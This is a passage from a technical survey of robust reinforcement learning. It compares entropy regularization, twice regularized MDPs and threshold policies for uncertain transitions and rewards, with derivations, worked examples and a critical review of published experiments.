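Another reason is that the distance accumulates over time. In the Gaussian example with a shift of β = 1, even a uniform policy's guarantee halves at every step. After ten steps, the bound is about a thousandth of what it would be without the adversary. The first inequality, with the KL divergence, gives a factor of 1/32 for the same change. Neither figure predicts the policy's actual loss, which would be zero if the reward were 1 everywhere.

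The most obvious objection is that the agent must train on r̄ instead of r. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge this limitation, since computing r̄ requires knowing how random each transition is. They reply that if the noise is the same everywhere, the entropy term is constant and the agent can train on ln r alone. They also argue that maximum-entropy RL implicitly solves a robust problem, though for a different reward.

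That other reward can be very different from the intended one. If the noise is constant and the agent trains on an ordinary reward r, inverting the formula for r̄ shows that the theorem concerns a reward proportional to exp(T r). In a 100-step task, a difference of 0.1 in the training reward becomes a factor of about 22,000. Dividing ln r by T has the same effect on the policy as training on ln r with an entropy coefficient of T, so a 100-step task would require a coefficient of 100.

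The next-state entropy is a reward term meant to protect the agent, but it can also lead the agent to take risks. Gleave and Toyer pointed out that adding it to the policy's entropy gives the joint entropy of states and actions, which favours risky actions.

Eysenbach and Levine also concede that their set differs from those normally used in robust control, such as sets that limit KL divergence. They leave open whether maximum-entropy RL is robust over those standard sets, and suggest that a negative answer would be useful to practitioners. They do not present the method as the best available for robustness, but it is appealing because it needs no trained adversary and only one extra setting, the entropy coefficient.

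Entropy can provide at most a bound on the worst-case return under changed dynamics. Ashlag and colleagues proved that no regularizer that depends only on the policy and the nominal transitions can turn the ordinary return into a worst-case return over transitions for every reward function. Their proof uses a constant reward, which gives every policy the same return whatever the transitions, so the regularizer would have to be zero. The small case above fails for the same reason, since its entropy terms keep growing with the number of steps even though the adversary cannot lower the return. An exact penalty for uncertain transitions must depend on the rewards, as the value regularizers of Derman and colleagues do through the value function.

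### Experiments on changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine tested the idea on simulated robots, using soft actor-critic as the maximum-entropy method. They trained each policy in the normal environment and changed the environment only during evaluation.

| Task | Change at test time | Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping | Different body masses | 30 episodes, 5 seeds | A large entropy coefficient at least matches two adversarial methods |
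| Pushing a puck | Three 3 cm blocks across the usual path | 100 episodes | High entropy often finds a way round, low entropy almost always collides |
| Pushing a puck | Puck displaced in a random direction after 20 steps | 100 episodes for each size of displacement | Only the largest coefficient copes with large displacements |
| Pressing a button | Button appears to be in a different place | 10 episodes | High entropy succeeds more often |
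| Inserting a peg | Hole moved to the worst position found by a search | Episodes of up to 200 steps | Both succeed up to 1 cm, only high entropy at 1.5 and 2 cm, neither beyond |

Tessler and colleagues introduced the two adversarial methods in the first test, PR-MDP and NR-MDP, in 2019. Both train the agent against an opponent who interferes with its actions. They use an older learning algorithm, DDPG, so soft actor-critic might have outperformed them for reasons unrelated to entropy. Eysenbach and Levine checked this by giving the older methods larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration noise. This made little difference, except that PR-MDP with larger networks became the best method for the hopping robot at high masses. Eysenbach and Levine also found that soft actor-critic was less robust with a small entropy coefficient than with a large one, which is better evidence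 that entropy was responsible.

The obstacle test isolates the effect of entropy more cleanly, because both policies came from the same code, with entropy coefficients of 0.01 and 0.00001. The high-entropy policy learned many routes to the goal, some of which avoided the blocks. A separate navigation task showed that random actions alone do not explain this result. Adding random noise to an ordinary policy sometimes took the agent around a new obstacle, but also into heavily penalized areas. The maximum-entropy policy moved precisely near those areas and varied its route only where there was room.

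Of these tests, only peg insertion used a real adversary, a search algorithm that looked for the worst hole position for each policy. Eysenbach reports in the blog post that, with shifts of up to 2 cm, the maximum-entropy policy succeeded in 95 per cent of trials and the ordinary policy almost never did.

These results are good evidence that entropy can help, but they don't test the theorem. The agents trained on ordinary rewards, and the paper does not describe using the pessimistic reward in any experiment. In the standard pushing task, rewards are negative, so their logarithm is undefined. The simulators also compute each next state deterministically, so a heavier body or a new obstacle makes some nominal transitions impossible. This puts the changed model at an infinite distance from the nominal one, outside the set for every ε. The button test altered the button's observed position,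 which simulates a sensor error rather than a change in the dynamics.

A simpler explanation fits the results better. An agent that has practised many routes, or has practised recovering from its own random actions, is more likely to have a usable response when something changes. If this is right, randomness along the policy's usual routes will not help when a change blocks all of them.

### Scattered obstacles and large walls

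Ashlag and colleagues tested that limit by comparing unregularized agents, agents regularized with policy entropy, and agents regularized with state entropy. The state-entropy agents also used a little policy entropy to keep training stable. For each type of regularization, the researchers chose the largest coefficient that reduced performance in the normal environment by less than 5 per cent. They trained 25 agents of each kind and evaluated each agent over 200 episodes.

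In the first environment, the agent had to cross an empty 8 × 8 grid from one corner to the opposite one. When small obstacles appeared all over the grid, the unregularized agent did poorly. Both kinds of entropy helped, policy entropy slightly more. When a large wall blocked part of the grid, state entropy did much better than policy entropy or no regularization. State entropy also did best when the goal moved to a random place, although policy entropy improved on no regularization.

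In the pushing task with a wall between the puck and the goal, policies trained with state entropy were again substantially more robust than those trained with policy entropy. This seems to conflict with Eysenbach and Levine's success with three blocks, but the two experiments used different obstacles, learning algorithms and coefficients. The 5 per cent limit on lost performance may also have ruled out the high coefficients that Eysenbach and Levine found necessary.

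Ashlag and colleagues attribute the difference to where each penalty adds randomness. Policy entropy tends to add variation around one main route, while state entropy spreads visits over several good routes. Their results for reward changes are consistent with this explanation. With policy entropy, the worst-case reward depends on how likely the policy is to choose each action in a given state. With state entropy, it depends on how often the policy visits each state, so the adversary can respond to the agent's whole route.

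State entropy is harder to use, however, because the agent must estimate it from the states visited in sample episodes, and the error shrinks slowly when the state has many dimensions. If the estimate comes from a single episode, the agent can maximize it by always taking the longest route to the goal, a deterministic policy that is no more robust. In the pushing task, the advantage over policy entropy was no longer clear with only four episodes per estimate. Performance in the normal environment hardly changed, so a user would have to test under disturbances to notice the problem.

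### Noisy actions and noisy sensors

Entropy can also make an agent safer by changing which states it visits. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must never enter certain failure states. It calls an action viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. A safe policy can only randomize over viable actions, so its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of the number of viable actions there.

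In a grid with four moves per square, a policy's entropy can reach 1.39 where all four moves are safe. Next to a cliff, where one move is fatal, the entropy of a safe policy can reach only 1.10. The agent gives up some entropy bonus at every step along the edge, so it may take a longer path further away. In a cliff-walking problem, Massiani and colleagues found that as they raised the temperature, the most likely path moved away from the edge and took longer to reach the target.

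This extra distance protects the agent if its actions are noisier in use than in training. The agent keeps this protection even if it always takes the most likely action in each state. Massiani and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently large finite penalty for failure gives the same most likely actions as an absolute ban on failure, so users can apply standard algorithms.

They stress that their policies continue to satisfy a safety constraint under stronger action noise, whereas Eysenbach and Levine's robustness guarantee concerns the return. Their evidence that staying away from the constraints produces robustness is also experimental, and they leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

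Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of noise in the agent's observations in chaotic systems, where small differences grow quickly. To separate the effect of entropy from differences between algorithms, they used only proximal policy optimization and trained ten models at each of five entropy temperatures. They measured robustness by the relative increase in cost after adding noise to the observations. They report that policies trained with entropy were more robust by this measure.

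They propose an explanation based on the trained network instead of an adversary. Entropy may lead training to solutions where small changes in the network's parameters have little effect, and they found that measures of this insensitivity were related to robustness. If so, some of the benefit comes from how entropy affects learning, which the theorems about optimal policies don't describe.

### Tasks that need precise actions

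Robustness through entropy has a drawback when only a narrow range of actions works. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that first chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, an action in the middle tenth of the allowed range gives a reward of 1, and any other action gives −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. The agent should choose the good state and then act precisely.

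With a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum-entropy value is −0.62 for the good state and −0.30 for the bad state. The bad state has the higher value because the agent can act completely at random there. The optimal maximum-entropy policy goes to the bad state about 58 per cent of the time. Soft actor-critic, restricted to a bell-shaped distribution of actions, centred it on the actions that lead to the bad state, while proximal policy optimization learned the correct choice. The preference for the bad state disappears if the temperature is below about 0.86.

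Zhang and colleagues proved that, in any MDP with continuous actions, one can insert extra states after a given state to make the maximum-entropy policy there follow any chosen distribution, without changing the ordinary optimal policy. Doing this at every state can make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. More training would not help, because the bad policy is optimal for the regularized objective. The bound of Geist and colleagues limits the loss when there are finitely many actions, but entropy over continuous actions has no lower limit, so choosing actions precisely can reduce the entropy bonus without limit.

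They then compared soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimization on six control tasks, with five seeds each. Soft actor-critic did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better on a two-link arm, a hopping robot and a navigation task with a wall. On the quadrotor task, it learned quickly in a simulator with simplified dynamics but always failed in one with realistic dynamics.

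A further test supports the explanation that entropy caused the failures, which the comparison between two algorithms does not show on its own. Zhang and colleagues trained a second value estimate without the entropy bonus, and their modified soft actor-critic used it in states where the two estimates differed greatly. This improved performance with the vehicle and the quadrotor. At one critical moment, the original policy steered the vehicle further off the path, while the modified one braked and turned back.

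These experiments measure how well agents learn a task, not how well they perform when the dynamics change afterwards. They still matter for robustness because Eysenbach and Levine achieved robustness only with relatively large entropy coefficients, which are the most likely to hurt performance on tasks that require precision.

Entropy regularization can also expose an agent to rare, large losses even when its model is correct. Suppose one action has a certain return of 1, and another loses 100 with probability 0.1 and gains 12.2 otherwise, for an average of 0.98. At temperature 1, the maximum-entropy policy gambles almost half the time and loses 100 in about one attempt in twenty, while the ordinary optimal policy always takes the certain return. Ashlag and colleagues used a similar construction to prove that, at any temperature, entropy regularization can worsen the average of the worst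 outcomes by an arbitrarily large amount.

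## Solving robust problems with two regularizers, 2021 to 2023

Entropy depends only on the policy, so it cannot be an exact penalty for uncertain transitions. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) started with a set of possible models and derived an exact penalty from it. Eysenbach and Levine had worked in the opposite direction, starting with a familiar regularizer and looking for the adversary it corresponds to.

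Derman and colleagues show that uncertain rewards lead to a penalty on the policy, and uncertain transitions lead to a penalty that also involves the value function. They call an MDP with both penalties a twice regularized MDP, or R² MDP. The extended version they wrote with Yevgeniy Men in 2023 adds a learning algorithm and experiments with neural networks. The main aim was to be faster than standard robust methods, which solve a minimization problem in every state at every iteration. A formula for the minimum makes this unnecessary.

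### From the uncertainty set to the penalty

The uncertainty set is s-rectangular and consists of a nominal model plus a set of reward changes R_s and a set of transition changes P_s for each state s. T denotes the ordinary Bellman operator of a fixed policy π under one model (P,r).

The first step is to describe the robust value function, the policy's worst-case value from each state, without mentioning a minimum. It is the largest function v for which

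v ≤ Tv in every state, for every model in the set.

Suppose v satisfies this inequality for one model. An ordinary Bellman operator preserves inequalities, so applying T to both sides gives Tv ≤ T(Tv). Repeating this produces a sequence that never decreases and converges to the policy's true value under that model, so v cannot exceed that value. If the inequality holds for every model, v cannot exceed the worst-case value. The worst-case value also satisfies the inequality, because the robust Bellman operator leaves it unchanged.

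Now suppose that only the rewards are uncertain, and let T₀ be the operator for the nominal model. The inequality at state s becomes v(s) ≤ [T₀v](s) + π·δ for every reward change δ in R_s, and it is enough to check the worst one. By the one-step identity, the worst change lowers the right side by σ(−π), where σ is the support function of R_s. The condition is therefore

**v(s) ≤ [T₀v](s) − σ_{R_s}(−π).**

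The largest function that satisfies the new inequality is the value function of a regularized MDP with Ω(π) = σ_{R_s}(−π). The robust and regularized values are therefore equal for every policy and every state, which is the reward theorem. Derman and colleagues use a general duality theorem for this step, but the definition of a support function is enough.

The penalty depends only on the policy, so the existing theory of regularized MDPs applies, and policy iteration has the same convergence rate as in an ordinary MDP. The theorem also gives a simple formula for improving a policy by gradient ascent. For an L2 ball of reward changes with radius α, the gradient is the expected value, over the state-action pairs the policy visits, of

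∇ ln π(a|s) × (q(s,a) − α π(a|s)/‖π‖).

The subtracted term is the amount by which the adversary reduces the reward of action a. Because the transitions are known, the agent can estimate this gradient from a single simulator of the nominal model. Earlier robust policy-gradient methods sampled outcomes from every model in the set and trained on the worst, which is possible only if the set is finite.

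### Why uncertain transitions bring in the value function

Let the adversary add Δ(s′|a) to the nominal probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. This changes [T₀v](s) by

γ Σ π(a) Δ(s′|a) v(s′), summed over actions a and next states s′.

Cutting a reward by 0.1 has the same effect wherever the agent goes next, but the effect of moving 0.1 of probability from one next state to another depends on the difference between their values. In the three-state example with p = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the good state G has a value of 3.98 under the best policy and the bad state B has 2.98. Moving 0.1 of probability from G to B lowers the computed value of the starting state by 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The move would have no effect if G and B had the same value.

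The change is still linear in Δ, so the derivation for rewards works again. Let v·π be the table with entries v(s′)π(a). The general theorem states that the robust value function is the largest v for which

**v(s) ≤ [T₀v](s) − σ_{R_s}(−π) − σ_{P_s}(−γ v·π).**

The two penalties add together because the adversary's choice of rewards doesn't restrict its choice of transitions. Eysenbach and Levine had analysed changes in rewards and transitions separately, which left open how a policy would perform if both changed at once.

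Unlike entropy, the second penalty cannot be fully specified before the problem is solved, because it depends on the value function that it helps to determine. This dependence arises because the damage from a changed transition depends on what the adversary does in later states. The theory of Geist and colleagues covers only regularizers that depend on the policy alone, so Derman, Geist and Mannor had to prove separately that repeated application of the new operator converges.

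### The ball case

For a general set, computing the support function can be as hard as the original minimization. For a ball, it is a dual norm. If the L2 norm of the reward changes in a state is at most α_r, and that of the transition changes is at most α_P, the total penalty is

**‖π‖ × (α_r + γ α_P ‖v‖).**

The policy and the value function separate because the sum of the squares of v(s′)π(a) is the sum of the squares of v(s′) times the sum of the squares of π(a). The other Lp norms separate in the same way. The norm of v covers all states, so an algorithm can compute it once per pass over the state space. The drawback of this simpler form is that the ball includes changes after which the probabilities no longer sum to 1.

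Write ρ for the bracket α_r + γα_P‖v‖. The best policy in a state then maximizes π·q − ρ‖π‖, so uncertain transitions have the same effect as a larger ball of reward changes. The adversary's worst response lowers the q-value of action a by ρπ(a)/‖π‖. At the best policy, all the actions that the agent plays have the same q-value after these cuts. Call this common level τ. It follows that

- the agent plays only actions with q(a) above τ, with probabilities proportional to q(a) − τ;
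- τ is the level at which the excesses q(a) − τ, taken as a vector, have length ρ;
- τ is also the guaranteed value.

In a problem with one state and one step, where actions 1 and 2 have rewards of 2 and 1, the level τ falls from 2 as ρ grows from zero. Only action 1 has a reward above τ until τ reaches 1, so the best policy is deterministic for every radius up to 1. At a radius of 2, the equation (2 − τ)² + (1 − τ)² = 4 gives τ = 0.18. The rewards exceed τ by 1.82 and 0.82, so the agent plays action 1 with probability 0.69 and action 2 with probability 0.31.

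| Radius ρ | Best policy: action 1, action 2 | Guaranteed reward | Guarantee if always action 1 | Guarantee for an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100%, 0% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 100%, 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 69%, 31% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 57%, 43% | −2.00 | −3.00 | −2.04 |

The agent randomizes in a state only if ρ exceeds the gap between its two best q-values, whereas a softmax policy always randomizes. If only the transitions are uncertain, doubling every reward doubles both the gaps and ρ, so the policy stays the same. With entropy regularization, the temperature would also have to be doubled to keep the policy the same.

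If the adversary has a separate ball for each action, the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, and the penalty is the average of α_r + γα_P‖v‖ over actions drawn from π, where the radii α_r and α_P can differ between actions. This penalty is linear in the action probabilities, so a deterministic policy is optimal.

### How large the transition ball can be

The convergence proofs limit the transition radius in two ways. With S states and L2 balls, the first limit is

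γ(1 + α_P√S) < 1, or equivalently α_P < (1 − γ)/(γ√S).

This makes the regularized operator a contraction. A problem with one state, one action and a reward of −1 at every step shows what goes wrong without it. With γ = 0.9, the ordinary value is −10. Since v is negative, the penalty 0.9α_P|v| turns the update into

v → −1 + 0.9(1 + α_P)v.

With α_P = 0.05, this converges to −18.2. With α_P = 0.2, the sequence starts −1, −2.08, −3.25 and decreases without limit. The adversary raises the "probability" of staying in the state to 1.2, and because 1.2 × 0.9 is greater than 1, later penalties weigh more than earlier ones. The largest allowed radius in this problem is just under 0.11.

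The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1:

| Discount factor γ | Largest α_P with 25 states | Largest α_P with 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.0011 |
| 0.99 | 0.0020 | 0.00010 |
| 0.999 | 0.00020 | 0.00001 |

L2 balls have to shrink as the number of states grows, and Ho and colleagues (2026) criticize the method for this. The criticism doesn't apply to L1 balls, for which the factor √S disappears and the size limit is (1 − γ)/γ for any number of states.

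Convergence also slows as the radius approaches the limit, because the contraction factor is γ(1 + α_P√S) instead of γ. With 25 states, γ = 0.9 and a radius of 0.01, the factor is 0.945, which nearly doubles the number of iterations needed to guarantee a given accuracy.

The second limit is that α_P may not exceed the minimum of uᵀP₀w, where P₀ is the table of nominal transition probabilities from the state, and u and w range over all non-negative vectors of length 1. Because P₀, u and w have no negative entries, this minimum is the smallest probability in the table. The limit therefore keeps every entry in the ball non-negative. Derman and colleagues wrote that the meaning of the minimum "remains unclear".

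Negative entries matter because the proofs assume that raising the guess for one state never lowers the computed value of any state. The derivation of the general theorem relies on this assumption, and so does the proof that a single policy is best in every state. The assumption fails in the three-state example. The starting state never leads directly back to itself, so raising its guess leaves the nominal part of its update unchanged but increases ‖v‖ and with it the penalty, which lowers the state's computed value.

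This second limit is very restrictive, because if even one state cannot be reached from s in a single step, the smallest probability is zero and the radius at s must be zero. That rules out the three-state example and almost any grid, board game or robot. The iteration still converges if the first limit holds, but the proof that it converges to a worst-case value no longer applies.

### Modified policy iteration

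Modified policy iteration is a standard way to solve an MDP when the model is known. The R² version starts from any guess v and repeats two steps:

1. Compute the q-values from the nominal model and the radius ρ from ‖v‖, then find the best policy in each state.
2. Apply the regularized Bellman operator for that policy m times to improve the guess.

The algorithm is value iteration when m = 1 and approaches policy iteration as m grows. Its first step requires finding the level τ in each state, which Derman and colleagues describe as a projection onto the set of probability vectors. If the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest q-value after the penalty.

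They tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward of 10 in one square, 1 in another and zero elsewhere. Each episode ended when the agent reached either reward. The uncertainty set was (s,a)-rectangular and the discount factor was 0.9. The table gives average computing times over five runs.

| Computation | Ordinary MDP | R² MDP | Robust MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the uniform policy | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
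| Finding the best policy, m = 1 | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |
| Finding the best policy, m = 4 | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 98.1 s |

The regularized method was thousands of times faster than the robust one and took two to three times as long as a method that ignored the uncertainty. The regularized and robust methods assigned the same value to the uniform policy, which Derman and colleagues took as numerical confirmation of the general theorem.

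The agreement is weak evidence because the uncertainty was tiny, with a reward radius of 0.001 and a transition radius of 0.00001. No square can be worth more than 10, so ‖v‖ is at most 50 and the penalty is below 0.0015 per step and below 0.015 in total, even over a long episode. When Derman and colleagues increased the transition radius, the optimal values of the two methods diverged. They attribute this partly to errors in the robust solver and partly to their formula, which ignores the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. With uncertain rewards and known transitions, the two methods continued to agree.

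### A faster baseline

The robust method in this comparison called a general-purpose optimization solver for every minimization, although much faster specialized methods already existed. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) uses the fact that, with an L1 ball, the worst case moves probability between only two next states at a time. Its algorithm follows these moves in order as the ball grows, instead of solving a new linear program each time. For s-rectangular sets, it adds a bisection search that divides the adversary's budget among the actions.

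They compared this with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on an inventory problem with 100 states. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, Gurobi took 13.96 seconds to apply the robust Bellman operator 200 times to all states, and the specialized method took 0.02 seconds. With an s-rectangular set, the times were 24.67 and 0.06 seconds. The specialized method solved the whole problem to a fixed accuracy in 0.01 seconds with an (s,a)-rectangular set and 0.15 seconds with an s-rectangular one.

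The methods they timed included robust modified policy iteration, the same algorithm as the robust baseline on the grid. With the specialized inner routine, it solved the 100-state problem in 0.03 seconds, while the baseline took about 100 seconds on a grid of 25 squares. Even Gurobi took only 0.07 seconds per pass over the 100 states, compared with about 1.8 seconds per iteration on the grid. The ratios are rough because the computers, programs and uncertainty sets differed, but they suggest that most of the thousandfold advantage came from a slow baseline.

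The theoretical gap in running time is also small. For one state, the R² update takes a number of operations proportional to the number of states times the number of actions, as in an ordinary MDP. The L1 method of Ho and colleagues adds a logarithmic factor if all next states have equal weight in the norm, and it allows only valid probabilities. But the L1 method slows down on harder problems. With 1,000 states and an s-rectangular set, it took 14 seconds with equal weights and 163 seconds with unequal weights.

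In 2021, the R² method had the advantage of generality, because it works for any norm and for uncertain rewards as well as transitions. That advantage has since narrowed, because the 2026 algorithms of Ho and colleagues also cover s-rectangular sets based on the L2 norm and on divergences such as KL. These algorithms are often only a logarithmic factor slower than methods for ordinary MDPs.

### Learning without a model

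The R² penalty has a clearer advantage when the agent doesn't know the nominal model and must learn from experience. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate q(s,a) towards a target, the reward received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Derman and colleagues subtract the penalty for an (s,a)-rectangular set from this target:

**r + γ max over b of q(s′,b) − α_r − γ α_P ‖v‖,**

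where v(s) is the largest estimate in state s. They proved that the estimates converge to the optimal robust q-values with probability 1, under the usual conditions that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The norm adds a number of operations proportional to the number of states, while the earlier robust version of Q-learning solves a linear program at every step.

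They tested the algorithm on Mars Rover, a task in which a rover crosses a 10 × 10 grid to reach a goal. Each step carries a small penalty, and hitting a rock ends the episode with a large one. One update took about 1.2 microseconds for ordinary Q-learning, 7.7 for the R² version and 30,000 for the robust version. The first two learned the task within 4 seconds, and the robust version took more than 2 minutes. The R² version's overall speedup over the robust version was therefore much smaller than its speedup per update.

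The theory does not fully cover this test. The agents trained in a grid where every move succeeded, so most transition probabilities were zero and no positive radius satisfies the second limit. With 100 squares, the test's radius of 0.01 satisfies the first limit only if γ is below about 0.91.

For problems with too many states to list, Derman and colleagues added the penalty to double DQN, a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network. The agent estimates ‖v‖ from a random batch of stored states and smooths the result over time. Because this estimate sums over the batch instead of averaging, a batch four times as large roughly doubles the penalty, so the batch size helps define the uncertainty set.

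The three test problems were standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountaincar). With neural networks, one learning step took about 0.25 milliseconds for the ordinary agent and 0.8 for the R² agent. The robust agent again had to solve an optimization problem at each step and took 7.3 to 7.8 milliseconds, about nine times as long as the R² agent.

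### Where did the robustness come from?

Derman and colleagues then tested whether the trained agents could cope with changed dynamics. On Mars Rover, they made the rover move in a random direction increasingly often. The R² and robust agents performed similarly, and their performance fell less than the ordinary agent's.

On the control tasks, they trained five agents of each kind in the normal environment and then varied physical properties such as mass and gravity. The R² agents did about as well as the robust ones, and both generally did better than the ordinary agents, except when the pole's mass changed in Cartpole, where all three performed similarly. In Mountaincar, the R² agents handled changes in gravity much better than the other two. In a further test, the environment changed suddenly at step 20, and the R² and robust agents again held up better under larger changes.

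The penalty in these experiments cannot explain these results, even though they appear to confirm the theory. Every state-action pair had the same reward radius and the same transition radius, so the penalty α_r + γα_P‖v‖ was the same for every action in every state. Subtracting it is equivalent to lowering all rewards by a constant. As with the constants in the entropy sets, this can change the best policy only if the agent influences how long the task lasts.

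In the three control tasks, the agent influences how long the episode lasts, but the reward already depends only on that length. The Cartpole agent receives 1 for each step that the pole stays up, and the other two agents lose 1 for each step before they reach the goal. Lowering all rewards by a constant doesn't change how the policies rank, as long as the constant is less than 1 in Cartpole. The R² agent and the ordinary agent therefore have the same optimal policy in each task.

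Mars Rover is similar. When every move succeeds, the best policy is to take a shortest route that avoids the rocks, and a larger penalty per step does not change this unless it makes crashing better than continuing. All three agents learned to reach the goal.

The measured differences must then come from how the agents learned or from chance, which is possible because there were only five agents of each kind in the control tasks and ten on Mars Rover. Exploration may have played a part. If the estimates start near zero, lowering all the rewards makes untried actions look better than familiar ones, so the agent tries more of them. In Mountaincar, the R² agents had already outperformed the other two kinds in the normal environment, which fits an effect on learning better than an effect on robustness.

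The penalty does change the best policy when the radii differ between actions, for instance because the agent has less data about some of them. It can also change it when the uncertainty set is only s-rectangular, because the penalty then includes the factor ‖π‖, which is smaller for policies that mix actions.

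## Which uncertainty sets keep the equivalence, 2022 to 2026

Derman and colleagues derived their penalty for uncertain transitions from a ball that includes "probabilities" that do not sum to one. Kumar and colleagues (2022) called this assumption unrealistic and required the adversary to take any probability it adds to one next state from others. The penalty changes but stays simple, as long as the adversary chooses separately in each state. Later work dropped the requirement that these choices be separate, with good results for uncertain rewards and much weaker ones for uncertain transitions.

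### Probabilities that sum to one

Take a single action in a single state, and let Δ(s′) be the change in the probability of moving to s′. The entries of Δ sum to zero, so subtracting the same number ω from every value has no effect on Δ·v. If the norm of Δ is at most α_P, the change lowers the expected next value by at most α_P‖v − ω‖\*. This holds for every ω, and by convex duality the adversary can reach the smallest of these bounds. The largest loss is therefore

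**α_P × spread(v), where spread(v) = min over ω of ‖v − ω‖\*.**

The spread around a central value thus replaces the norm of v. The best central value depends on the ball.

| Ball of changes | Central value ω | Spread of v | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | midpoint of the highest and lowest values | half the gap between them | moves α_P/2 from the best next state to the worst |
| L2 | mean | square root of the sum of squared deviations | shifts each probability in proportion to the deviation |
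| L∞ | median | sum of absolute deviations | takes α_P from each state in the upper half and gives it to the lower half |

Suppose there are two next states, each with a value of 10. Moving probability between them does no harm, and the L2 spread is 0, but the L2 norm of (10, 10) is 14.1. If the values are 10 and 0, the adversary can do harm by moving probability to the second state. The spread rises to 7.1, while the norm falls to 10. The plain ball therefore gives the larger penalty to the harmless case. Its penalty also grows if the user adds a positive constant to every reward, which leaves the spread unchanged.

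In the three-state example, the adversary can change the transitions of the better action in s₀ within an L2 ball of radius 0.05. This lets it move 0.035 of probability from G to B, which lowers the value of s₀ from 3.32 to 3.15. The penalty with ‖v‖ lowers it to 2.29, a reduction about six times as large.

The correction also helps with convergence. If the radii are small enough, every model in the set is a valid transition model, and the robust Bellman operator contracts by the usual factor γ without the extra limit that Derman and colleagues needed.

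### Threshold policies

If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, the agent subtracts α_r + γα_P spread(v) from the q-value of each action, using the radii for that action, and plays the action with the highest result. If the set is s-rectangular, the penalty in a state is

**‖π‖\* × (α_r + γα_P spread(v)).**

The rule for the best policy under an L2 ball has a counterpart for every Lp ball, which Kumar and colleagues derived. With ρ again standing for the bracket, the guaranteed value τ is the level at which

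Σ (q(a) − τ)ᵖ = ρᵖ, summed over the actions with q(a) above τ.

The agent plays only these actions, with probabilities proportional to (q(a) − τ)ᵖ⁻¹. Kumar and colleagues call this a threshold policy. The table shows it for three actions with q-values of 5, 4 and 1, and ρ = 3.

| Ball | Guaranteed value τ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3.00 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| L2 | 2.44 | 62% | 38% | 0% |
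| L4 | 2.12 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| L∞ | 2.00 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A softmax policy at temperature 1 would play the third action 1.3 per cent of the time. The threshold policy gives it zero probability until ρ exceeds 5 for the L2 ball, or 7 for the L1 ball. The 7 is the sum of the gaps between the third action and the two better ones.

Kumar and colleagues see a practical advantage over entropy regularization, whose coefficient is usually arbitrary, because their coefficient follows from the uncertainty radii and the spread of the values. The user still has to choose the radii, but they have a meaning outside the algorithm. Reversing the sign of the penalty gives a bonus for uncertain actions, which Kumar and colleagues relate to existing exploration methods that assume the best model in the set instead of the worst.

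### Running times

For L1, L2 and L∞ balls, the extra work is finding the spread once per pass and, in some s-rectangular problems, sorting the actions. With S states and A actions, a pass takes on the order of S²A operations in an ordinary MDP, and sorting adds SA log A. As the number of states grows, the extra work therefore shrinks toward zero relative to the work of an ordinary pass.

Kumar and colleagues timed value iteration on randomly generated problems. The figures are multiples of the time for an ordinary MDP.

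| Method | 50 states, 10 actions | 100 states, 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular L1, L2 and L∞ | 1.3 to 1.9 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| s-rectangular L1, L2 and L∞ | 1.2 to 2.4 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| (s,a)-rectangular L10 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| s-rectangular L10 | 41 | 41 |
| (s,a)-rectangular L1, linear programming | 6,622 | 16,714 |
| s-rectangular L1, linear programming | 4.9 million | no result |

The L10 ball takes longer because its spread and threshold have no closed form, so the program finds them by binary search. Linear programming is a weak baseline, since Ho and colleagues had published much faster methods for L1 balls in 2020. The comparison with an ordinary MDP is more informative and shows that these robust problems take little extra time to solve. Kumar and colleagues did only a few runs, and they measured only time, so the experiment doesn't show how the policies perform when the model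 is wrong.

They also outline a version that learns from experience. It estimates the L2 spread from the running mean and mean square of the values of visited states. This estimate gives more weight to states the agent visits often, whereas the formula weights all states equally.

### Small radii and impossible transitions

The sum-to-zero condition allows negative probabilities. Kumar and colleagues rule these out by assuming that the radii are small enough. For an L1 ball, α_P/2 may not exceed the smallest nominal probability. With larger radii, the set again contains impossible models, and the formula gives only a lower bound on the worst case. In the three-state example, action 1 leads to G with probability 0.3. An L1 ball of radius 0.8 lets the adversary subtract 0.4 from that probability, which gives s₀ a value of −0.47, although no reward is negative and the true worst case is 0.

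This limit matters for rare events. An agent that has seen a transition once in 100 tries estimates its probability at 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.01. A set that covers two standard errors contains negative probabilities. The specialized L1 method of Ho and colleagues does not have this limit, because it stops taking probability from a state when none is left.

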